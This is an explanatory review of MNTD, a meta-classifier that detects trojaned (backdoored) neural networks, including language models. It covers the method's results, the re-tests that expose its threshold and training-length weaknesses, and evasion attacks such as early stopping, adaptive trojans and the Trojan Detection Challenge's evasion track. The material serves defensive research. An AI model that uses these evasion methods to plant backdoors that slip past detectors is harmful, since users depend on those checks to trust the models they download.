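# Reception and limits of MNTD, Xiaojun Xu's meta-classifier for detecting neural trojans

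## How MNTD works and what its authors reported

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) is a method for detecting whether a neural network contains a trojan. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker builds into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Xiaojun Xu and five co-authors at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign developed MNTD and first described it in a 2019 preprint, *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. MNTD trains one neural network, the meta-classifier, to classify other neural networks as clean or trojaned from their outputs.

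### Trojans, and how to score a detector

The standard example of a trojan comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, but added doctored pictures to its training data. These showed stop signs with a small sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) and were labelled "speed limit". The network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a network trained without the doctored pictures. Someone who downloads such a network and checks it on ordinary pictures will therefore find nothing wrong. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

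MNTD does model-level detection, meaning it classifies a whole network as trojaned or clean before anyone uses it. Dataset-level detection instead searches the training data for doctored examples, and input-level detection checks each input as it arrives. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the training data and the model, while the defender has a small set of clean data and does not know what trojan to expect. The defender can send the network inputs and read back a confidence for each class, but cannot see its parameters (black-box access).

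The meta-classifier gives every network a score, and a higher score means that a trojan is more likely. Xu and colleagues evaluate the scores by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three trojaned models score 9, 6 and 3, and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible trojaned-clean pairs, all except 3 against 5, so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Adding 10 to all six scores would not change the AUC, because it measures only the ranking. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) criticizes AUC for providing no threshold for judging a single model.

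### From shadow models to a score

The meta-classifier needs training examples of networks labelled "clean" and "trojaned". No ready-made collection exists, so the defender trains their own, called shadow models, on the small clean dataset. Shadow models do the same task as the target model, the network under inspection. The defender makes clean ones by training repeatedly from different random starting parameters. Trojaned ones are harder to make because the defender does not know which attack to imitate.

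Jumbo learning gets around this by imitating a great many attacks, each drawn at random from a broad family. Every draw fixes a rule for turning a clean input $\mathbf{x}$ into a triggered input $\mathbf{x}'$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = (1-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t} + \alpha\,\mathbf{x}\big)$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ sets the trigger's shape and position, with a 1 wherever the trigger covers the input and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern $\mathbf{t}$ holds the trigger's content, such as its pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's transparency. The input is unchanged outside the mask. Inside it, $\alpha = 0$ means that the trigger completely overwrites the input. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a trigger pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, only slightly brighter than before.

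The formula covers two common attacks. A modification attack uses a small opaque patch, and a blending attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole input. For sound, the mask selects a span of time. In each draw, the defender also chooses the wrong label that the trigger should produce and the share of the data to poison, between 5% and 50%. The defender then adds the triggered, relabelled copies to the clean data, trains one shadow model on the mixture, and repeats the process with a new draw.

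Next, MNTD turns each network into a list of numbers that describes its behaviour. The defender feeds the network ten fixed inputs, called queries, and joins the ten outputs end to end. On a task with ten classes, this makes 100 numbers per network. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* points out that in the released code these numbers are logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The meta-classifier, a small fully connected network with two layers, converts the 100 numbers into the score.

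Much depends on which ten queries the defender sends. A trojaned network behaves like a clean one on nearly every input, so queries picked at random reveal little. Query tuning therefore treats the queries as something to learn, along with the meta-classifier's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_{10}}\;\sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i;\theta),\,b_i\big)$$

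Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the joined output of shadow model $i$ on the ten queries, $b_i$ is 1 if that model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the meta-classifier gives more weight to the wrong answer. The queries start as random noise, and gradient descent then adjusts their values and $\theta$ together. This requires gradients to pass back through the shadow models, which is possible because the defender owns them. The defender only has to run the finished queries on the target model, so the inspection itself is black-box.

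Xu and colleagues credit a similar technique to Oh, Augustin and colleagues, who trained a "metamodel" in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) to infer a hidden network's architecture and training details from its outputs. Without query tuning, MNTD's AUC fell by as much as 30%. The tuned queries for handwritten digits concentrate on small local patterns. Xu and colleagues guess that this is because most jumbo triggers are also small and local.

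Words are discrete, so gradients cannot adjust them directly. For text, Xu and colleagues instead tune the queries in the embedding space, the continuous vectors into which a language network first converts its words. The defender therefore needs access to the target model's embedding layer, which is more than black-box access.

### Detection results and cost

The experiments used five datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, Irish electricity-meter readings from homes and businesses, and movie reviews. For each, the attacker received a random half of the training data and the defender a separate 2%, or about 1,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. The defender trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models. For the test, Xu and colleagues trained 256 clean target models per dataset and 256 trojaned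 ones for each attack. The blending attack cannot be applied to text, so there were nine combinations of dataset and attack.

Xu and colleagues compared MNTD with four earlier detectors. Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that pushes any input to that label, and it flags the network if one label needs a suspiciously small change. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for doctored examples in the training data. STRIP blends inputs and checks whether the network's predictions stay unusually confident. The table gives the best result among the four for each task.

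| Dataset and attack | MNTD, jumbo (AUC) | MNTD, one-class (AUC) | Best earlier detector (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, modification | 99.77% | 61.63% | Neural Cleanse, 92.43% |
| MNIST, blending | 99.99% | 50% or less | Neural Cleanse, 89.94% |
| CIFAR-10, modification | 91.95% | 63.99% | Spectral Signatures, 88.37% |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 95.45% | 73.77% | STRIP, 81.45% |
| Speech, modification | 99.90% | 87.45% | Neural Cleanse, 91.21% |
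| Speech, blending | 99.83% | 85.91% | Neural Cleanse, 96.68% |
| Electricity, modification | 98.10% | 94.36% | Spectral Signatures, 56.50% |
| Electricity, blending | 99.98% | 99.98% | Activation Clustering, 93.48% |
| Movie reviews, modification | 89.23% | 50% or less | Spectral Signatures, 95.70% |

The nine jumbo figures average 97.1%. The comparison with other detectors deserves less weight, because Xu and colleagues had to re-implement most of them and adapt those that weren't designed to judge whole models. They concede that the comparison is unfair to Spectral Signatures and STRIP. The triggers in the test trojans were generated in nearly the same way as those in the shadow models, though no attack setting appeared in both. So the 97% measures how well the meta-classifier detects new trojans similar to those it was trained on, in networks that had 25 times as much training data as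 the shadow models.

The one-class column comes from a simpler version of MNTD that learns only from clean shadow models and flags any model that looks different from them. It matched the jumbo version on blended electricity readings but was at or below chance on blended digits and on movie reviews. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Training on clean models alone was not enough, and most of the method's success depends on training the meta-classifier on trojaned models too.

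On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, for a total of roughly 14 hours. After that, inspecting a model takes 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At these speeds, MNTD takes less total time than Neural Cleanse only after about 860 inspected models, all on the same task, because a new task needs new shadow models. That suits a model marketplace better than a person checking a single download. A defender can train fewer shadow models, since Xu and colleagues already got good results with 128 of each kind on the two image datasets. Even so, the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its survey of attacks on machine learning, identifies the need to train thousands of shadow models as the limitation of this approach.

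### Trojans and networks unlike the training examples

The generalisation tests matter more than the headline average because an attacker may use an attack outside the jumbo family. Each test changes something about the target models or the defender's data from the main experiment.

The jumbo patches were single squares of at most 5 × 5 pixels. Xu and colleagues also tested five shapes that alter many more pixels, including an apple, a heart and a watermark. AUC for these ranged from 96.73% to 99.93% on MNIST and from 89.38% to 97.57% on CIFAR-10. They also tested triggers made of separate pieces, such as one altered pixel in each corner of an image, or a "yes" at the start of a review and an "oh" at the end. AUC for these ranged from 93.21% to 100% across the five datasets.

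**All-to-all attacks.** Every jumbo trojan steers triggered inputs to one chosen label. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. MNTD scored 99.95% on MNIST, 98.62% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the electricity data. Neural Cleanse, which assumes a single target label, dropped to about 52% on the two image sets. The attack mostly failed on speech and movie reviews, so there was little to detect.

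Jumbo learning plants trojans by poisoning training data. Xu and colleagues also tested MNTD on trojans planted in two other ways. In a parameter attack, the attacker has no access to the training data: an algorithm computes a trigger to fit an existing network, reconstructs plausible inputs from the network, and retrains it on those. In a latent attack, the attacker releases a network with an unfinished trojan that becomes active only when the user adapts the network to their own task. MNTD's AUC on parameter attacks was 99.99% for MNIST and 98.87% for CIFAR-10; on latent attacks it was 99.07% and 92.78%, respectively. The latent attack is a particularly fair test because its inventors published it after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD.

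**Unseen architectures.** In the earlier tests, the shadow models had the same architecture as the target. Xu and colleagues then tested six well-known architectures on telling dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs, leaving each out of the shadow models in turn and giving the defender 10% of the training data. AUC ranged from 81.25% for ResNet-18 to 89.84% for DenseNet-121, clearly above chance but well below the other results. Each figure is based on only 32 target models, 16 clean and 16 trojaned. By the usual formula, that gives a standard error of around seven percentage points, so the ranking of the six architectures means very little. The trojans came from the jumbo family, so no target model combined an unfamiliar architecture with an unfamiliar attack.

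Finally, the defender trained the shadow models on data from another source. With USPS digits in place of MNIST, MNTD scored 98.82% on modification attacks and 99.57% on blending attacks. Ten hand-picked TinyImageNet classes replaced CIFAR-10, with rockets in place of aeroplanes and camels in place of horses. There the score for modification attacks fell most, from 91.95% to 83.41%, while the score for blending attacks held at 93.78%.

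### The claim, and two features of the experiments

Taken together, these results support a fairly specific claim. Trojans of many kinds change a network's outputs on suitably tuned queries. The change is regular enough for a classifier to learn it from examples, and what the classifier learns carries over to triggers, goals and methods of attack that it has never met. This is a claim about a behavioural signature, a difference in what trojaned and clean networks output, and it is a surprising one, because the ten queries are the same for every target model and the defender never has to find the trigger. (Xu and colleagues make a further claim for a randomised variant, MNTD-robust, which they report at around 90% AUC against attackers who know the whole system.)

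How widely the claim applies depends on the networks tested, and those tested on CIFAR-10 were weak. Clean shadow models classified only 39% of photographs correctly, and clean target models 61%. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reports accuracies of about 93% to 95% on the same dataset for clean networks of four deep architectures, and about 80% for those of a shallower one, VGG11. MNTD's shadow models are weak by design, since a defender with plenty of data would not need someone else's network. The weakness of the target models is harder to justify, because Xu and colleagues motivate the method by describing users who download a network when they cannot train a good one themselves, and few people would choose one that is wrong four times in ten. The released code trains these target models for only four passes through the data.

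The clean and trojaned targets also shared their training settings. This is a sensible experimental control, because only the poisoning can then explain a difference in scores. But longer training or a different batch size also changes a network's outputs, and the experiments never required the meta-classifier to distinguish such changes from the effect of a trojan. A defender inspecting a downloaded model usually doesn't know how long its maker trained it.

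## Independent re-tests under changed conditions

Researchers who propose a new trojan detector or a new kind of trojan now often compare it with MNTD, which they also treat as typical of its class. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, divide the detectors that inspect finished networks into trigger inversion and meta-classification, and use MNTD as their example of the second. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same example, though it credits MNTD to the wrong team. According to the survey, such detectors depend heavily on how well their training examples cover the models they will inspect. Several teams have tested that dependence in MNTD, most of them without designing trojans to evade it.

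### A high AUC without a usable threshold

Huming Qiu and six colleagues ran the most detailed re-test in April 2022, for *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They used MNTD's released code and sampled the triggers with jumbo learning, so the trojans were the same kind that MNTD trains on.

A user needs a threshold score to decide whether a single downloaded network is trojaned. The released code uses the median score of the test models, which works because exactly half of them are trojaned, but someone inspecting one network has no such set. Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models used to train the meta-classifier, which a defender would have. They tested this threshold with five meta-classifiers for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10, running each on 256 clean and 256 trojaned models per attack. Accuracy in the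 twenty tests ranged from 49.8% to 52.5%, about the same as random guessing.

This can happen even when the AUC is high, as an invented example shows. Suppose the detector's threshold is the shadow models' median score, which is 0. Two clean targets score 4 and 5, and two trojaned targets score 8 and 9. Each trojaned target outscores each clean one, so the AUC is 100%. But all four scores are above 0, so the detector flags all four models and is right about only two. A threshold of 6 would separate them perfectly, but there is no way to work that out from the shadow models' scores.

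All ten meta-classifiers gave the test models a higher median score than the shadow models. One MNIST meta-classifier had a median of −4.69 on the shadow models and 15.70 on the test models. Given a high AUC, an accuracy of exactly 50% almost certainly means that the detector flagged all 512 models as trojaned. At its best, it cleared about a dozen of the 256 clean models.

To set the threshold, the defender needs clean reference models trained on about as much data as the target and for about as long. A few dozen might be enough for a rough threshold, but making them takes data and knowledge that MNTD assumes the defender lacks. Held-out shadow models wouldn't help, because they are trained on the same 2% of the data as the other shadow models and would score just as low.

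### Longer training raises the score

Qiu and colleagues suspected that differences in training had shifted the scores. In the released code, the shadow models train for 100 passes through 2% of the data, while the target models train for four passes through 50% of it. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 images, both schedules give a clean model 1,000 parameter updates.

To test this suspicion, they trained new CIFAR-10 targets, changing one setting at a time for either the clean or the trojaned targets, and kept the meta-classifier unchanged. When they trained the clean targets for eight epochs instead of four, AUC on modification attacks fell from 96% to about 50%. When they trained the trojaned targets for one epoch instead of four, AUC on blending attacks fell to about 65%.

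Batch size and the amount of data mattered in the same way, with AUC falling whenever the clean targets got more training or the trojaned targets got less. Smaller batches mean more updates per pass, and AUC fell when the clean targets had batches of 32 instead of 100 or the trojaned targets had batches of 400. It also fell when the clean targets had more data or the trojaned targets had less. With 256 targets of each kind, an AUC near 50% has a standard error of only two or three percentage points, so the large drops are not noise.

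Qiu and colleagues infer that the meta-classifier gives high scores to well-trained models, whether or not they contain a trojan. In a more realistic test, they trained 20 clean and 20 trojaned networks on all of CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, using VGG11, a deeper architecture. Both kinds classified about 80% of ordinary images correctly, and the triggers worked 99.99% of the time. The median score was 46.83 for the clean networks and 45.18 for the trojaned ones, with an AUC of 43.2%. When the clean networks were trained for 100 epochs, their median score rose to 82.86 and the AUC fell to 13.3%. A clean network then outscored a trojaned one in about 87% of pairs, so a user who relied on the ranking would mostly reject clean networks and keep trojaned ones.

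### How far the convergence explanation goes

Part of the inference is well supported, namely that training length changes the score enough to outweigh any effect of the trojan. Even with only 20 networks of each kind, 13.3% is about four standard errors below chance.

The 43.2% is weaker evidence. Its standard error is about nine percentage points, so the true figure could be 50% or even 60%. The VGG11 test also changed the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training at once, while every shadow model had the original small architecture. Xu and colleagues got AUCs of 81% to 90% on unfamiliar architectures, but they had trained their meta-classifier on five others. The re-test did not include the original small network trained to convergence, with and without trojans, so it is unclear whether full training erased the signature or VGG11 was too unfamiliar to the meta-classifier.

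In the mismatched tests, training lengths always differed in a way that hurt MNTD. In a real marketplace, they would vary among both clean and trojaned models, and some of the differences would help the detector, so its AUC would probably be between 50% and 96%. But an attacker can create the mismatch that hurts MNTD by stopping training early, provided that the trojan already works.

When clean and trojaned targets were both trained for four passes, the AUC was 96%, so something raised the trojaned models' scores. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the trojan "sub-task", which always converges, rather than to the presence of a trojan. The difference is hard to see, since a network in which that sub-task has converged has a working trojan.

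Some of MNTD's original success could come from trojaned models receiving more training than clean ones, if the score rises with the amount of training. The poisoned copies give a trojaned model between 5% and 50% more updates per pass. This surplus can't be the whole explanation, because the clean targets needed 100% more training before the AUC reached chance. Most likely, the trojan and the amount of training both raise the score, and MNTD can't separate the two effects.

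Qiu and colleagues did not try the obvious remedy, which is to train shadow models for many different lengths of time so that the meta-classifier learns to ignore training length. One obstacle is that the defender has only 2% of the data, and no number of passes through 1,000 photographs will produce a network like one trained on 50,000. Another is computing time. Qiu and colleagues estimate that training one ResNet50 properly takes about an hour, and at that rate 4,096 shadow models would take 171 days on one graphics card.

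MNTD came out as the least robust of the three detectors in the study, but the other two failed as well. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index from the sizes of the triggers it finds, one per label:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{smallest size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median distance from the median}}$$

Neural Cleanse flags a network if its anomaly index exceeds 2. With only two labels, both trigger sizes lie equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and Neural Cleanse can never flag a two-class network. On deep networks with more classes, it classified both the clean and the trojaned version correctly in only one of eight combinations of architecture and dataset. The third detector, ABS, searches for single neurons that can force a label. It missed trojans when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data, although the triggers worked more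 than 99% of the time.

A journal version, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), adds a fourth detector and lists "single-model justification" and "hyperparameter sensitivity" among five causes of failure. Xu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

### Fully trained networks and other target labels

Bo Li, a co-author of MNTD, returned to the method as a co-author of *UMD*, which proposes a rival detector based on trigger inversion. The target networks there were much better than those in MNTD's own experiments. Xiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to about 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (200 passes) and about 88% on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes (80 passes). They trained a different architecture to about 98% on GTSRB, which contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign (100 passes). The triggers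 were a small coloured patch and a very faint X across the whole picture.

Xiang and colleagues trained one MNTD meta-classifier per dataset with the original code. The trojans in its shadow models all had a single target label. The researchers concede that "a proper threshold is hard to choose", so they picked one afterwards from the test scores to give an overall false-positive rate of 5%. This is close to the calibration a defender would want to do using clean reference models trained just like the targets.

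The table shows the share of trojaned networks that MNTD detected. For comparison, it includes K-Arm, a trigger-inversion detector whose threshold Xiang and colleagues set in the same way. In the random all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network classify inputs from each class as another class chosen at random.

| Detector and trojan | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, single target label | 45% | 25% | 55% |
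| MNTD, random all-to-all | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| K-Arm, single target label | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| K-Arm, random all-to-all | 45% | 75% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trojaned networks, or ten for all-to-all attacks on Imagenette, and the threshold is based on only ten clean networks per dataset. The 45% is nine networks out of 20, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the differences between datasets mean little. The gap between MNTD and K-Arm on single-target trojans is much too wide to be due to chance, and K-Arm's results show that these trojans were not especially well hidden. Calibration keeps MNTD's false alarms down, but most of the trojaned networks still score no higher than the clean ones near the threshold.

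The zero detection rates seem inconsistent with the original paper, in which MNTD had an AUC of 98.62% on all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. The change of metric explains some of the gap, since AUC measures ranking across all thresholds and a detection rate is measured at only one. But a detector that misses every trojaned model at a 5% false-positive rate can't have an AUC above 95%, so there must be another cause.

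The label mapping is one possible cause. The original mapping, which shifts every class to the next, is one very regular case of the random mapping. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and threshold, MNTD detected nine of 20 single-target trojans and none of 20 all-to-all ones, so the mapping seems to matter. But it can't be the main cause, because MNTD also did poorly on single-target trojans.

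Xiang and colleagues blame the target models' architecture, which differed from that of the shadow models. They did not test this by training shadow models with the same architecture. They had also trained the targets for up to 200 passes through the data, so the results fit the convergence explanation just as well. Both probably contribute, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

In an independent test, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that MNTD with query tuning reached an AUC of 96.0% on an ordinary trojan in Android malware classifiers, but only 51.8% to 54.5% on a selective trojan that protects one malware family. In *TrojanDec* (2025), MNTD's detection accuracy was between 50.5% and 55.7% on trojaned image encoders, networks that turn pictures into general-purpose features for other classifiers to use. These encoders are very different from the classifiers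 for which Xu and colleagues designed MNTD.

### Training intensity in language models

Other trojan defences are also sensitive to test conditions. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate these defences, describes more than 3,000 experiments with five common attacks. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) focused on training. Their meta-classifier is related to MNTD but sends no queries. It uses five statistics of the parameters in each layer, such as the average and the maximum, to detect a weight signature (a regular difference in parameters) instead of a behavioural one. The design comes from a winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. They trained it on 100 models that had ordinary training settings.

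The researchers then planted trojans in three ways. Moderate training poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Conservative training poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) and also stopped at 70%. Aggressive training used five times the moderate learning rate and continued for 200 passes. The table shows the share of trojaned models that the meta-classifier detected. The RoBERTa figures average three types of trigger.

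| Model and task | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base, hate speech | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Base, film reviews | 50% | 73% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 77% | 17% | 7% |

All the trojans worked. In the RoBERTa-Base models, the trigger succeeded at least 74% of the time under every training recipe, and accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. The drop also affected DBS, which is a trigger-inversion detector rather than a meta-classifier. Its detection rate fell from 90% on moderately trained hate-speech models to 57% on conservative ones and 43% on aggressive ones. Yan and colleagues give no false-positive rates for these tests, so the figures show only how many trojans the detectors missed.

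Trojaned models escaped MNTD when they had less training in the CIFAR-10 tests by Qiu and colleagues, but in Yan and colleagues' language-model tests, more training was the most reliable way to escape detection. The second result contradicts the idea that detectors are more likely to flag well-trained models, although that idea might still hold for MNTD, which reads outputs rather than parameters. In both cases, the models that escaped differed from those used to train the detector. When Yan and colleagues plotted the parameter statistics, the aggressively trained models lay far from the meta-classifier's training examples, while the conservatively trained ones lay close to the moderate ones. They suggest adding aggressively trained models to the training set, which is the language-model equivalent of varying the shadow models' training length, but they did not test this.

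## Trojans designed to escape detection

Most of the trojans in those re-tests escaped MNTD even though they weren't designed to. An attacker who knows which detector a marketplace uses can also design a trojan to evade it. Xu and colleagues tested such an adaptive attacker, who knew everything about MNTD, including the meta-classifier's parameters and the ten tuned queries. The attacker's trojaned networks always passed as clean, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs and the trigger's success rate fell only negligibly.

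### MNTD-robust and the secret it needs

A defender could respond by keeping the trained meta-classifier secret. Xu and colleagues also propose a variant, MNTD-robust, that requires keeping much less secret. The defender sets the meta-classifier's parameters to random numbers and tunes only the queries, on the same shadow models as before. In the earlier formula, this means holding $\theta$ fixed and minimising over $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_{10}$ alone. The tuned queries depend on the random numbers, so an attacker who doesn't know the numbers won't know the queries.

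The random draw therefore works like a password, giving the defence some protection even if the attacker knows the whole procedure. Replacing it takes fairly little computation, because a new draw requires new queries but no new shadow models.

In the test, the attacker knew the defender's procedure but not the random weights the defender had drawn for the meta-classifier. The attacker drew their own weights, tuned queries to match, and built trojaned networks that evaded the resulting detector. The table shows how well the defender's detector identified these networks.

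| Dataset and attack | MNTD-robust, ordinary trojans (AUC) | MNTD-robust, adaptive attacker (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, modification | 99.37% | 88.54% |
| MNIST, blending | 99.54% | 81.86% |
| CIFAR-10, modification | 96.97% | 94.83% |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 84.39% | 75.60% |
| Speech, modification | 96.61% | 88.86% |
| Speech, blending | 91.88% | 90.45% |
| Electricity, modification | 99.92% | 97.27% |
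| Electricity, blending | 99.97% | 88.79% |
| Movie reviews, modification | 96.81% | 94.78% |

On ordinary trojans, an untrained meta-classifier averages 96.2% if the defender tunes the queries, compared with 97.1% for plain MNTD. This suggests that tuning the queries can account for most of the detector's performance.

Against the adaptive attacker, MNTD-robust's average AUC is 89.0%, far better than plain MNTD's, though at an AUC of 75.60% about one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues write that detection sometimes improved under attack, and they infer that evading the wrong meta-classifier can make a trojan easier to detect. Their numbers don't support this. The attack lowered MNTD-robust's AUC on all nine tasks. On two of them, modified CIFAR-10 and movie reviews, its AUC under attack was higher than plain MNTD's on ordinary trojans, but MNTD-robust was already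 better than plain MNTD on those tasks before the attack.

The 89% also depends on the attacker. Xu and colleagues designed both the attack and the defense, and their attacker prepared for a single random draw. They did not test an attacker who prepared for many possible draws, which would be the natural next step for someone who knew the procedure.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which independent teams built and detected trojans. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries. The official page by Mazeika and colleagues lists three of MNTD's authors, Xu, Huichen Li and Bo Li, among the organisers. MNTD later failed the test they helped to set.

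For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, and split them evenly into training, validation and test sets. The networks classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) or GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. The architectures ranged from five-layer convolutional networks to vision transformers. Some triggers were patches and others covered the whole image. The organisers made all the trojans harder to detect than usual ones.

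Teams received the training networks with labels that marked the trojaned ones. They could train any detector on these networks but could not make more trojaned ones, a rule meant to stop teams with more computing power from gaining an advantage.

MNTD's AUC was only 63.4%, although these conditions should have suited it. In the re-tests, it had failed on networks unlike its shadow models, but here the training and test networks came from the same source. There were also about 250 labelled networks per dataset, about as many as the 128 of each kind that had given Xu and colleagues good results. The table compares MNTD and two other existing detectors with the winning team in each track except the evasion track, where teams built trojans instead of detecting them.

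| Track and measure | Winner | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUC) | 99.98% | 73.7% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Target label (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% | 41.6% | 28.6% |
| Trigger location (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% | not tested | 5.5% |
| Final round (AUC) | 100% | 60.3% | 49.0% | 49.8% |

Every network in the target-label and trigger-location tracks was trojaned. Teams had to name the label that the trigger produced in the first track and mark the area it covered in the second. Trigger location was scored by overlap, which is the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. Xu and colleagues had not designed MNTD for either task, so the organisers changed its output layer. It scored 28.6% on target labels, far below the winner's 98.6% but above the roughly 6% expected from random guessing, so its outputs still carried some information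 about the trojans.

In the evasion track, each team built 200 trojaned MNIST networks to the organisers' specifications, with triggers that worked more than 97% of the time. An evaluation server then trained MNTD on these networks and on clean networks the teams had not seen. It used cross-validation, so each round tested MNTD on submitted networks left out of that round's training.

This gave MNTD a large advantage over its position in Xu and colleagues' own test, where the attacker responded to a finished detector. Here, the detector learned from examples of the attack it had to catch, and the winning teams still reduced its performance to chance. As far as the organisers knew, nobody had completely fooled MNTD under such conditions before.

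The server also ran two simpler detectors, fixed in advance. A team's score was the highest AUC among the three detectors, and the lowest score won. The top three teams scored 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%. Ordinary trojans scored 94.1%, and the organisers' own evasive trojans scored 73.9%.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the scoring. It rewarded teams for pushing the AUC of the two fixed detectors below 50%, even though a defender can turn an AUC of 30% into one of 70% by reversing the detector's ranking. Some of the effort therefore went into trojans that a defender could detect by reversing these detectors' scores. With a correction for this, all the winning methods still beat the organisers' own trojans. The flaw has little bearing on the MNTD result, because the server trained MNTD afresh on each submission, so it could learn which way to read the outputs.

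For the final round, the organisers used the evasion method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to produce 1,000 MNIST networks, half of them trojaned. MNTD and ABS did no better than chance. Two teams reached an AUC of 100%, including Di Tang, who had also won the evasion track, and a third reached 99.7%.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan's success against existing detectors is weak evidence that it can escape all possible ones. This was true of their own trojans, which evaded three well-known detectors but were caught by new ones in the same competition. Two of the winning methods, from the Exness team in the detection track and the IUB team in the final round, classified networks by their parameters instead of their outputs. The organisers suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large trace in the parameters. If so, a trojan with no behavioural signature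 that MNTD can find could still be detectable from the network's parameters.

The winners of the detection track achieved their near-perfect scores with hundreds of labelled examples from the same source as the test networks, which a defender facing an unknown attacker would not have. When Yan and colleagues applied one winning entry's design to language models and varied the attacker's training, its detection rate fell as low as 0%.

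There may also be a confound, because the organisers trained their trojaned networks by a different procedure from their clean ones. A classifier that reads parameters could score well by recognising the procedure, without having learned anything about trojans. Clean networks made by the same procedure as the trojaned ones would have tested this, but Mazeika and colleagues do not describe any.

### Why an AUC of 0 is not invisibility

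Xu was later joint first author of *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which found that an attacker who adapts to MNTD can reduce its AUC to between 0% and 19% while the trojans keep working.

An AUC of 0 is a less complete defeat than an AUC of 50%, because it means that the detector separates trojaned networks from clean ones perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. Suppose two trojaned networks score 1 and 2, and two clean ones score 8 and 9. No trojaned network outscores a clean one, so the AUC is 0. If the defender multiplies every score by −1, the AUC becomes 100%. A trojan that the detector could not distinguish from a clean network would give an AUC of 50%, and reversing the scores would not change it. MNTD's near-chance result on the selective Android trojan in *Jigsaw Puzzle* is much closer to this second case.

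Reversing the scores is not a practical defence by itself. Ordinary trojans score high, so a reversed detector would miss them, and the defender doesn't know in advance which kind of attacker they face. But a very low AUC shows that the outputs of the trojaned networks still differ from those of clean ones.

Sahabandu and colleagues prove that, at the optimal solution of an idealised contest between attacker and detector, trojaned and clean networks have identical output distributions, which would reduce the detector's AUC to 50%. In their experiments, however, when the detector retrained last, its AUC was between 62% and 88% in seven of the eight tests and 28% in the other. In most cases, the trojans had evaded one version of MNTD but still had a behavioural signature that a newer version could learn. The evasion track is stronger evidence against MNTD because the freshly trained detector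 stayed at chance there.

### Theoretical limits on detection

Experiments can show only whether particular detectors succeed or fail. Cryptographers have asked whether a trojan could escape every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, it could.

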